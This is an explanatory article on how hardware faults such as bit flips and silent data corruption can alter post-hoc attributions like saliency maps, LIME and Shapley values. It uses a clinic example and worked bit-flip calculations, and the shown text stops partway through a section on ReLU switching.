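# Are explanations of AI models reliable when the hardware is faulty?

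## Hardware faults and post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate program, called an explainer, computes after the model is trained. Most of these explanations are attributions, which give each feature of the input (such as a pixel, a word, or a patient's age) a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. The explainer runs the model, often many times, on processors and memory that can be defective, and its users normally assume that the hardware worked.

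Suppose an eye clinic uses a neural network to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A heatmap appears next to each grade so the specialist can check whether the network relied on the lesions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents heatmaps of this kind for a real grading network. Now suppose a memory cell in the clinic's computer wears out, so that one bit in one of the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) reads 1 instead of 0. The next photograph still gets the right grade, but the fault changes its heatmap so that part of the bright area lies on healthy tissue. No error message appears, and the specialist has no heatmap from the fault-free network for comparison.

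Many more papers use explanation methods to diagnose faults in motors, solar panels or chemical plants. Those faults are in the machine that the model monitors, whereas this section covers faults in the computer that runs the model.

### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists them as separate threats to a system. A fault is the cause, such as a worn memory cell. An error is a wrong value inside the machine, such as the weight that the processor reads from that cell. A failure is an externally visible departure from the service that the system should deliver. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault, when activated, produces an error,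 the error propagates to the system's boundary and causes a failure, and that failure can be a fault for whatever depends on the system.

In the clinic, the worn cell has no effect until the processor reads the weight stored in it. The wrong weight then makes one neuron's output wrong, and that output feeds the next layer. If the grade changes, the system has failed. If only the heatmap changes, whether the system has failed depends on what it is for. In a clinic that shows its doctors heatmaps, the heatmap is also an output, so changing it is also a failure.

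*Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, by Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, describes how faults spread through neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most of them. A fault alters a value in a circuit, and the error passes through the program's instructions into the output of a layer. There it may appear as a single wrong number, a wrong row or column, or a wrong block, and later layers compute with the corrupted values. Sometimes the program crashes or the operating system hangs, which makes the failure noticeable. The other outcome is silent data corruption, in which the system delivers a wrong result without any error signal. Gnad and colleagues call this corruption critical if it changes the predicted class or the detected objects, and tolerable if it changes only the numbers behind them. "Tolerable" suits a system whose only output is the class, but a more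 neutral term is "prediction-preserving fault", meaning a fault that leaves the predicted class of a given input unchanged.

### Kinds of fault and their causes

A transient fault disturbs a computation once and leaves no lasting damage to the circuit. The standard example is a bit flip, where a neutron from cosmic radiation strikes a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A flipped bit in a stored weight stays wrong until software writes the weight again. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) points out that these flips can accumulate because neural networks in use read their weights without rewriting them.

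An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same spot. For instance, a circuit may be too slow only when the chip is hot or the supply voltage dips. Engineers usually model a permanent fault as a stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0, or always reads 1, whatever the program writes to it.

The causes overlap with these kinds only loosely. Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Special Session*, name four for AI chips:

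- Manufacturing leaves small variations between transistors, and sometimes outright defects such as a short circuit or a poor contact.
- Thousands of arithmetic units that switch at the same moment make the supply voltage droop, and a signal then arrives too late or a bit flips.
- Ageing slows circuits and makes memory cells less stable. Makers generally discard chips with stuck-at faults before they reach safety-critical products, but ageing can create new ones in the field.
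- Radiation flips bits even at sea level, and because a network reuses each weight many times, one flip can enter many multiplications.

Bits can also flip in ordinary main memory (DRAM) because each cell stores its bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks. Commercial modules therefore refresh every cell, usually at least once every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing uses energy, so some designers of small devices refresh less often and accept some bit flips.

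### Why many faults have no visible effect

Most chip faults never affect the output a user sees. The simplest reason is that a stuck-at fault, which fixes a bit at 0 or 1, has no effect if the bit already holds that value, at least until someone loads new weights. Many memories also have an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

The network's own arithmetic removes further errors. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, outputs zero for every negative input, so a fault that turns −3 into −5 doesn't change its output. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values and drops an error in any of the others. At the end, a classifier reports the class with the highest score, and a score that falls from 0.90 to 0.87 is usually still the highest. Unlike in the earlier steps, the error remains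 in the score, but the reported class doesn't show it.

Researchers measure such effects by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults in simulation or on a device. Ruospo and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into the weights of two image networks, one bit at a time, with roughly 9,000 randomly chosen faults in most layers. They called a fault masked if the output was unchanged, safe if the confidence in the top class changed by less than 5%, and unsafe if the confidence changed more or the top class changed. They adapted these criteria for the second network, which locates objects in a picture. A fault can therefore count as safe even if it made the network's internal values wrong.

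Gnad and colleagues report the same pattern from physical experiments in which they ran networks on GPUs in a neutron beam. On an older GPU with error correction switched off, between 5.5% and 8.0% of the silent corruptions changed the result, depending on the network. The rest, more than nine in ten, altered the output numbers without making the answer wrong. Switching error correction on cut silent corruptions to between a tenth and a fifth of their former rate. But 15.5% to 61.1% of those that remained changed the result, because error correction protects memory but not the units that do the arithmetic.

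### Why the position of the bit matters

Because of how computers store numbers, flipping one bit of a weight can change it far more than flipping another. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers in two's complement. The eight bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the integer is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. Multiplying this integer by a fixed scale factor gives the actual weight. For example, 37 is stored as 00100101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 36, a change of 1. Flipping the highest bit, the sign bit, gives −91, a change of 128, or half the range.

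Kundu and colleagues found that flipping the sign bit did the most harm in a small 8-bit network. With 250 sign-bit flips in each layer, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 1 to 2%. On pictures of clothing, 40 flips per layer were enough to cause such a drop. Twenty sign-bit flips in a single column of the weight matrix reduced accuracy only when the column was one of the first ten, which hold the weights of the ten output neurons.

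Larger systems often use 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign $s$, eight bits give an exponent $E$, and 23 bits give a fraction $m$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1 + m)$$

The weight 0.5 has $E = 126$ and $m = 0$. Single flips change it as follows.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
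| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Any ordinary non-zero weight smaller than 1 in size, like the 0.5 in the last row, has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. The same flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity, and one between 1 and 2 into "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Gnad and colleagues mention both values among the effects of radiation on the internal values of networks.

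All the unsafe faults that Ruospo and colleagues observed came from exponent bits; faults in sign and fraction bits were masked or safe. This differs from the 8-bit result because the number formats differ. In floating point, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, which is little if the weight is small, whereas in an 8-bit integer it always changes the stored number by 128. Ruospo and colleagues warn against generalising further, since even updating the weights could change how a network responds to faults.

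### How attribution methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ the features of the input $x$. A forward pass computes $f(x)$ by running the input through the layers to the output. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and uses values from the forward pass to compute the gradient, whose entries $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measure how sensitive the score is to each feature.

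**Gradient × input** is about the cheapest method. It multiplies each feature by its gradient:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The scores add up exactly to the output for a linear model without a constant term, but not necessarily for other models. With $f = x_1 x_2$ and both features equal to 1, each feature scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. A worse problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues point out, is that the gradient is zero where the output has levelled off, so a feature that raised the output from 0 to 1 gets a score of 0.

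**Integrated Gradients** is their remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradients along it. In practice a sum over $m$ steps replaces the exact average:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

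Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example $x_1 x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same example to show how much the scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit.

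**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks, stops the backward pass partway. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For every map $A^k$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ positions and uses the average as a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

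The result $L$ is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in one common network, which software can enlarge to the size of the picture. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. Computing the heatmap requires only one forward pass and one partial backward pass.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) also works backwards but does not use gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and call it the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron $k$ then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

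$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. The fraction is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so one common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. LRP needs one forward pass and one backward sweep, and the backward sweep uses the weights and the neurons' outputs directly.

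**LIME** needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. LIME makes many altered copies $z$ with random parts removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

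where $z'$ lists which parts are present and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. There is no backward pass, but every copy costs a model run. Ribeiro and colleagues give a timing example with 5,000 copies; an explanation for a large image network of the time took them about ten minutes.

**Shapley-value methods** borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when it has only the features in the set $S$, with reference values in place of the rest. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it changes the score:

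$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, which is over a million for 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of Shapley-based attributions, and a shortcut called Kernel SHAP. The paper proved that a linear fit like LIME's yields the Shapley values under a particular weighting of the sets, which is heaviest for sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the sets, but it often averages each $v(S)$ over several reference inputs, which multiplies the number of runs.

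| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | usually 20 to 300 | one per forward run |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, down to the chosen layer |
| LRP | 1 | 1, with relevance in place of gradients |
| LIME | one per altered copy, often thousands | none |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ with a single reference input | none |
| Kernel SHAP | sampled sets × reference inputs | none |

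LIME and Kernel SHAP sample at random, so two explanations of the same input can differ even on fault-free hardware (re-run noise). Explanations from different methods differ more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between two heatmaps is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless both use the same method, baseline and random samples.

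## What an explanation describes when the hardware is faulty

A heatmap shows what drove a computation, and faulty hardware may perform a different computation from the one the network's developers tested. Bosio (2021), in *REliable hardware for TRUSTworthy artificial INtelliGence*, warns that on compromised hardware "any attempt to explain AI decisions risks to be inconclusive or misleading".

The sentence comes from Alberto Bosio's summary of RE-TRUSTING, a project he coordinated from the Institut des Nanotechnologies de Lyon, with partners at the LIP6 computer science laboratory in Paris, at Inria in Rennes and at the company Thales. The French National Research Agency (ANR) funded it with about €807,000 for 42 months from January 2022. Bosio described it as the first project to include the effect of hardware reliability on explainability. He wrote the summary to propose the research,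 so the warning is a motivation rather than a finding. He gave no experiment or example to support it, and the agency disclaims responsibility for the text. The outline of a doctoral project at LIP6, EDITE de Paris' *Architectures matérielles fiable pour l'Intelligence Artificielle de confiance*, repeats the warning in French almost word for word, also as motivation.

The project's later papers concern predictions. In *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, Pappalardo, Piri and colleagues (2024) injected faults into a systolic array, a grid of simple units on a chip that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. The array ran a small network that reads handwritten digits. They built on *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (2023), which simulates the circuit for one channel of a layer and finishes the run in ordinary software.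 Each fault altered one bit of a weight on its way into a unit. They sorted the faults into masked, tolerable and critical, much as Ruospo and colleagues used masked, safe and unsafe. However, they counted any fault that raised the top class's probability as tolerable, however large the rise. Some of their designs used approximate multipliers, simplified circuits that save energy but give slightly wrong products even without faults.

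| Arithmetic in the array | Masked | Tolerable | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, exact | 47.6% | 29.2% | 23.2% |
| 8-bit, exact | 64.7% | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| 8-bit, approximate multiplier "2R5" | 27.0% | 55.7% | 17.3% |
| 8-bit, approximate multiplier "34P" | 74.2% | 23.0% | 2.8% |

Pappalardo and colleagues single out multiplier 34P because it cut critical faults to about an eighth of the 16-bit level. Tolerable faults fell much less, from 29% to 23%, and rose to 56% with multiplier 2R5. Tolerable faults matter for explanations because they change the output numbers while leaving the predicted class the same. A design with fewer critical faults could therefore still produce many altered heatmaps. Pappalardo and colleagues did not compute heatmaps, so nobody knows whether this happens.

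Ruospo and colleagues, whose work RE-TRUSTING also helped fund, likewise compared only predictions. In slides that credit the project, *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy and Sustainable Deep Neural Networks*, Bosio lists hardware faults under "the problem of explainability" but reports results on efficiency and resilience. Haralampos Stratigopoulos, who led RE-TRUSTING's work at LIP6, also co-wrote a paper with other funding (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025). *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* treats trustworthiness as a matter of reliability, testing, fault tolerance and security. The project appears to have published no measurement of an explanation under a fault, so the warning is still based only on argument.

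### The argument behind the warning

Bosio doesn't spell out his reasoning. A plausible reconstruction goes as follows:

1. Users read an explanation as the validated model's reason for the output in front of them.
2. The explainer works from whatever the hardware computes when it runs the model.
3. A fault can change that computation without anyone noticing.
4. So the users' reading depends on fault-free execution, both when the model made the prediction and when the explainer ran.

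The reading in premise 1 combines two ideas. A clinic tests its network on many photographs before using it, and the specialist interprets a heatmap with those tests in mind. She also wants to know about this particular grade. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) reflects the second idea. It defines an explainable decision as one for which someone can identify the properties of the input that caused the particular output, and can answer "what-if" questions about it. On healthy hardware, the same function passed the tests, produced the grade and answers the what-if questions, so nobody has to distinguish the two ideas. On faulty hardware, the function that produced the grade may differ from the one that passed the tests. Engineers of critical systems already treat part of this match as something to prove. UPHF's *Projet SMART-DNN*, a French university project, aims, among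 other things, to guarantee that the embedded model conforms to the development model.

Premise 1 is also the least certain of the three, because it concerns what people have in mind. It fits a doctor or a loan officer better than an engineer who is debugging a device and wants to understand whatever is running on it.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from how explainers work, because every explainer computes its scores from model runs on that hardware. Silent data corruption supports premise 3, and *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) describes it in the parameters of large language models as well.

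An explanation from a faulty machine can still be right, because many faults have no effect on the result, so the conclusion is weaker than Bosio's sentence may suggest. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the explanation is unchanged too. For example, a ReLU may hide a wrong value for the original photograph but let it through for one of LIME's altered copies, where a missing patch has made that neuron's input positive.

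### Which model the explanation describes

Let $f$ be the intended model, the function that the trained weights compute on fault-free hardware, and let $\tilde f$ be the faulty model. The results the specialist gets depend on which of the two models ran, and when.

With a permanent fault, such as the clinic's worn memory cell, the network uses the bad weight both when it grades the photograph and whenever the explainer runs it. Prediction and explanation both come from $\tilde f$, so the heatmap can correctly show why the network gave this grade. But it misleads the specialist if she treats it as evidence about the network that passed the tests. She may report that the network has learned to rely on healthy tissue, and its developers will then search the training data for a problem that is in a memory chip. A transient flip in a stored weight has the same effect until someone reloads the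 weights.

Even a permanent fault can affect a prediction and its explanation differently. A defective arithmetic unit corrupts only the numbers the software sends to it, and Ruospo and colleagues note that the pattern of corruption depends on how the software schedules the work. An explainer that runs copies of the input in large batches, or that needs a backward pass, uses the chip differently from a single prediction. The explanation may then describe a different faulty function from the one that made the prediction.

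Now suppose that a transient fault disturbs only the prediction. By the time the explainer runs, the hardware computes $f$ again, so the explanation describes the intended model although $\tilde f$ produced the output. This does little harm if the fault left the grade unchanged. If the fault changed the grade from mild to severe, the explanation badly misleads the specialist. Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, and here the software uses it to explain "severe". The heatmap shows her the regions that count most towards "severe" in a network that would have graded the eye as mild. It does not show that a flipped bit caused the grade. Software that explains whatever class the new run predicts would at least reveal the mismatch, provided it compares that class with the original grade.

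If a transient fault hits only the explainer, the validated model's prediction is still correct but the explanation is damaged. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the explanation combines 999 runs of $f$ with one run of $\tilde f$ and strictly speaking describes neither. The fault can also strike after the last model run, for instance in LIME's linear fit or in the finished list of scores, and then the error has nothing to do with any version of the network. The specialist may reject a sound grade because of the damaged explanation. When the fault hits a model run, how likely that is depends on how much the run counts in the final scores.

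The clinic could also compute its heatmaps on another machine, such as a healthy server. The explanation then describes $f$, so it shows the specialist how the validated network treats this photograph, whatever the clinic's own device did. If the device has the worn cell, however, the heatmap doesn't explain why the device gave its grade. It may falsely reassure her, because the server's heatmap highlights the lesions even if the device relied on something else. She could notice the discrepancy only if the two machines gave different grades.

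*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* counts the ability to "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision as part of explainability. Saving the photograph and the original weights is not enough, because a server without faults would replay the intended computation. Replaying the actual computation would require the weights as they stood in the device's memory, or the intermediate values. *HistoTrust* (2023) combines secure hardware with a blockchain to trace the behaviour of neural networks on small embedded chips. A tamper-proof record can establish which output a device gave, but not whether that output was correct. Developers also compress networks to fit them on such chips, so a server running the uncompressed original computes a slightly different function even if neither machine is faulty.

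### Why explanations are more exposed than predictions

Suppose that each run of a model has a probability $p$ of one in a million of suffering a transient fault, independently of the other runs. The figure is for illustration only. A single prediction then has a 0.0001% chance of being hit. For an explanation that takes $n$ runs, the chance that a fault hits at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small,}$$

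which is about 0.1% for 1,000 runs. LIME with 5,000 copies comes to 0.5%. Exact Shapley values for 20 features need 1,048,576 runs, and the chance rises to about 65%. If the clinic grades 100,000 photographs a year and uses 1,000 runs to explain each, it should expect a fault to hit a prediction once in ten years and to hit 100 explanations every year.

These numbers don't apply to permanent faults. A permanent fault affects every run that uses the defective part, so extra runs add little to the risk. The numbers also include faults that are masked, meaning that they don't make the result wrong. Nearly half of the faults injected into the 16-bit array of Pappalardo and colleagues were masked.

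The effect of one corrupted run on an explanation depends on the size of its error and on how the explainer combines the runs. In a plain average of 1,000 runs, an error of size $e$ in one run shifts the result by $e/1000$. If the explainer uses class probabilities, $e$ is at most 1 and the average moves by at most 0.001, unless the fault corrupts the stored probability itself. Gradients and raw scores aren't limited to this range, so a flipped exponent bit can produce a value near $10^{38}$, which is still about $10^{35}$ after division by 1,000 and far outweighs the other runs.

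Many explainers don't weight their runs equally, either. With 20 features, the formula for Shapley values gives the run on the complete input a weight of 1/20 in every feature's score. A run with ten of the 20 features gets a weight of

$$\frac{9!\,10!}{20!} = \frac{1}{1{,}847{,}560}$$

So an error of 0.5 in the run on the complete input shifts every score by 0.025, while the same error in the ten-feature run shifts each score by less than a millionth. Most of the million runs are on medium-sized sets, so although there is a 65% chance of a hit, it would probably change the scores very little unless the error were enormous.

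### Is a changed explanation simply a faithful one?

A defender of explanation methods could reply that a heatmap should change when a fault changes the model, because a faithful explanation reflects the model it was computed on. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. A map of that kind could look much the same however many weights were wrong. A faithful heatmap might expose the fault. In the clinic, where the grade is still correct, the bright patch on healthy tissue may be the only visible sign of the fault.

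This objection is a good one for permanent faults, where "misleading" is too strong a word for an explanation that correctly describes the machine in use. It works less well for transient faults. If a fault disturbs the prediction, the explanation is faithful to $f$, which didn't produce the output. If a fault disturbs the explainer run, the explanation mixes two functions and is faithful to neither.

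To spot the fault from a heatmap, the specialist would also need to know what the heatmap should have looked like, but they have only the one. A bright patch on healthy tissue has more common causes than a bad memory cell. The network may have learned a wrong pattern in training, or the explanation method may be unstable. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives an example in which slight random noise on a picture of a handwritten 3 made LIME's explanations vary substantially.

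A heatmap that looks wrong is weak evidence of a hardware fault. Suppose that 1% of the heatmaps from fault-free runs look wrong to the clinic's specialist and, generously, that every fault makes a heatmap look wrong. Among the clinic's 100,000 explanations a year, she would then see about 1,100 odd heatmaps, only 100 of them caused by faults. She would have little reason to suspect the hardware when she saw one.

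Tools that look for bit flips avoid this difficulty by using a reference. When a clean copy of a language model is available, Karamat and Saif compare the suspect model's outputs, hidden states and activations with those of the copy. *BARE-AI* (2026), a defence against deliberate bit-flip attacks, records statistics of each layer's activations during normal operation and looks for departures from them. An engineer with a reference, such as stored heatmaps for a few test photographs, could treat a changed explanation as a symptom of a fault. The objection makes little difference to a user who has no reference and does not suspect a fault.

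### Explaining a decision and explaining the hardware

The word "explainable" has a different meaning elsewhere in Bosio's summary. An attribution explains a model's decision, whereas RE-TRUSTING calls AI hardware "explainable" if it comes with an assurance that it is fault-free and so neither compromises nor biases the decisions. The project page of INL, Bosio's institute in Lyon, gives nearly the same definition. By that definition, a paper that counts critical faults contributes to explainability even if it explains no decision, which may be why the project's output looks so much like ordinary reliability research. The assurance would still be valuable to a user of heatmaps, because a heatmap can't show that the hardware ran without faults.

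In *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*, Speith, Speith and colleagues (2023) use "explainable hardware" (XHW) in a different sense. They start from a general definition by Chazette and colleagues, under which a system is explainable in some aspect, to a given person in a given context, if someone can supply information that enables the person to understand that aspect. Hardware is an aspect of any computer system, so they conclude that explaining only the AI is insufficient. They also borrow a definition of trustworthiness from Kästner and colleagues, in which a system must work properly and the person must be justified in believing that it does. A heatmap may help the specialist judge the network, but it gives her no justification for believing the memory works.

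Understanding a chip's design doesn't establish that the chip has no faults, such as a stuck cell, and a chip can work perfectly even if nobody outside the factory understands its design. Speith and colleagues are mainly concerned with opaque designs and with manufacturers who might tamper with a chip. They list five existing approaches: trusted manufacturing, standards and certifications, open hardware, testing and verification, and physical analysis. These mostly give information about how the chip was designed and built, and would not reveal a cell that wore out later unless someone repeated the tests on the device in use.

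Speith and colleagues also asked 18 hardware experts how applicable each approach is to different groups of people. For end users, such as the specialist in the clinic, no approach averaged as high as the middle of the five-point scale. Standards and certifications came closest, with a mean of 2.6. The sample was small and included no end users, and recruitment began in the researchers' own professional networks. The researchers advise caution about what hardware experts say on behalf of others.

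Explanation methods can also help protect networks from hardware faults. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses LRP scores to find the weights that contribute most to a network's output and to choose which ones to protect with triple redundancy, which runs three copies of a component and takes the majority result. In tests on the image network VGG16, bit flips in the weights with high LRP scores reduced accuracy more than flips in random weights or in the largest weights. The scores are meant to describe the intended model, so this method too needs working hardware while they are computed.

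## How a single fault changes an attribution

Consider a model with two features and the score

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

The model predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Its parameters are 8-bit integers in two's complement, $w_1 = 40$, $w_2 = 8$ and $b = 0$, and the input is (1, 1). The score is 48, and gradient × input gives the attribution (40, 8), so the first feature counts five times as much as the second. Single bit flips have the following effects.

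| Bit flipped | New value | Score | Class | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48 | A | (40, 8) |
| Bit worth 64 in $w_2$ | $w_2 = 72$ | 112 | A | (40, 72) |
| Sign bit of $b$ | $b = -128$ | −80 | B | (40, 8) |
| Sign bit of $w_1$ | $w_1 = -88$ | −80 | B | (−88, 8) |
| Lowest bit of $w_2$ | $w_2 = 9$ | 49 | A | (40, 9) |

Flipping the bit worth 64 in $w_2$ keeps the class at A and raises its score, but makes the second feature appear to matter more than the first. Flipping the sign bit of $b$ changes the class but leaves the attribution the same, because $b$ doesn't appear in the gradient. Flipping the sign bit of $w_1$ changes both, and flipping the lowest bit of $w_2$ changes neither noticeably. A user therefore can't infer from the class whether the attribution has changed, or vice versa.

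All the attributions in the table explain the score for A. Software that explains the predicted class would switch to B after the bias fault and report (−40, −8). When comparing explanations with and without a fault, both have to explain the same class, or what is only a change of sign will look like a change in how the model uses its inputs.

The model stores only 24 bits, so it is easy to test flipping each one. Flipping any of the three sign bits changes the class, while the other 21 flips preserve it. Seven of those 21 are in $b$ and leave the attribution unchanged. The other 14 alter a weight. Of these, eleven keep the first feature ahead, two produce a tie, and one reverses the ranking. These proportions depend on the chosen weights and are not evidence about real networks.

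FullGrad, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, accounts for biases by adding separate terms for them to gradient × input. After the bias fault, the input attributions would still be 40 and 8, and the bias term would be −128, for a total equal to the score of −80. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the bias no share. It splits the −80 between the inputs in the ratio 40 to 8, which gives about (−67, −13), so the fault reverses the signs of both input attributions.

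### The margin protects the class only

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, work out how far a network's parameters must move before the predicted class can change. Their condition uses the margin $\gamma$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. For a correct prediction, this is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ alters the class, then

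$$\gamma \le 2^{(p-1)/p}\, L\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_p$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the parameters. The number $p$ selects the way of measuring size. A single bit flip changes one parameter by some amount $\delta$, so the size of $\Delta\theta$ is $|\delta|$ for every $p$. With $p = 1$ the factor in front of $L$ is 1, and the class is certain to survive if

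$$\gamma > L\,|\delta|$$

In the two-feature model, setting B's score to 0 gives a margin of 48, and $L$ is 1 at the input (1, 1), so the condition covers every flip worth 32 or less. Flips worth 64 all raise the score in this model, so the class survives them too, even though the condition doesn't cover them. The condition is therefore sufficient for survival but not necessary. For floating-point weights it can be useless, because a flip in the highest exponent bit makes $|\delta|$ about $10^{38}$ and no margin is that large.

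*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also treats the gap between the top two classes as an indicator of robustness. Its bounds allow every weight in a layer to change by up to a fixed amount. A bit flip changes one weight, possibly by a large amount, so a bound wide enough to include the flip also allows many changes that did not happen.

Neither condition limits the change in an attribution. Suppose $b$ is 127 in the two-feature model. The score is now 175, and none of the 24 possible flips can change the class, because the worst of them lowers the score by 128, to 47. But the attributions can change as much as before. The flip worth 64 in $w_2$ still gives (40, 72), and the sign flip in $w_1$ still gives (−88, 8), although it no longer changes the class. With the smaller margin, a user might have noticed a fault from a wrong prediction,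 but now the only visible sign is the explanation.

Formal proofs of robustness have the same limitation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that either proves that flipping up to a given number of bits cannot change a network's predicted class anywhere in a region of inputs, or finds the vulnerable parameters. They tested it on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. At the input (1, 1), no single flip changes the predicted class of the model with $b = 127$, but its explanations can still be badly wrong.

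Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove a much more general version of this point. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns every input the same class as the first but has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary. They construct it by dividing the inputs into regions with one class each and shifting $g$ by a constant within each region so that its sign matches the class. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, so the gradient differs from that of $g$ only near a boundary, where the function has to cross zero.

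Two models can therefore assign the same class to every input and still have gradients that differ by any amount. Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On a credit risk data set, separately trained models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. Those differences came from training, so they don't show how often a hardware fault has such an effect.

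### Neurons that switch on or off

In the linear model, a weight error of 64 changes one attribution score by 64. A network with ReLUs can react much more strongly, because each ReLU passes a gradient when its input is positive and blocks it when the input is negative. Add one such neuron to the model:

$$s = 40x_1 + 8x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1 - 101x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the neuron's input is −1, so the neuron is off. The score is still 48 and the attribution still (40, 8). If a fault flips the bit worth 2 in the weight 100, the weight becomes 102, the neuron's input rises to 1 and the neuron switches on. The score only rises from 48 to 49, but the attribution changes to (142, −93), so the second feature now appears to count strongly against class A.

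Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, analyse the same effect for changes to the input. For a ReLU network, the surface on which the output is constant has sharp kinks, and the gradient can turn abruptly from one side of a kink to the other. They derive a bound on this turning only for networks that use a smooth substitute for the ReLU,

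$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

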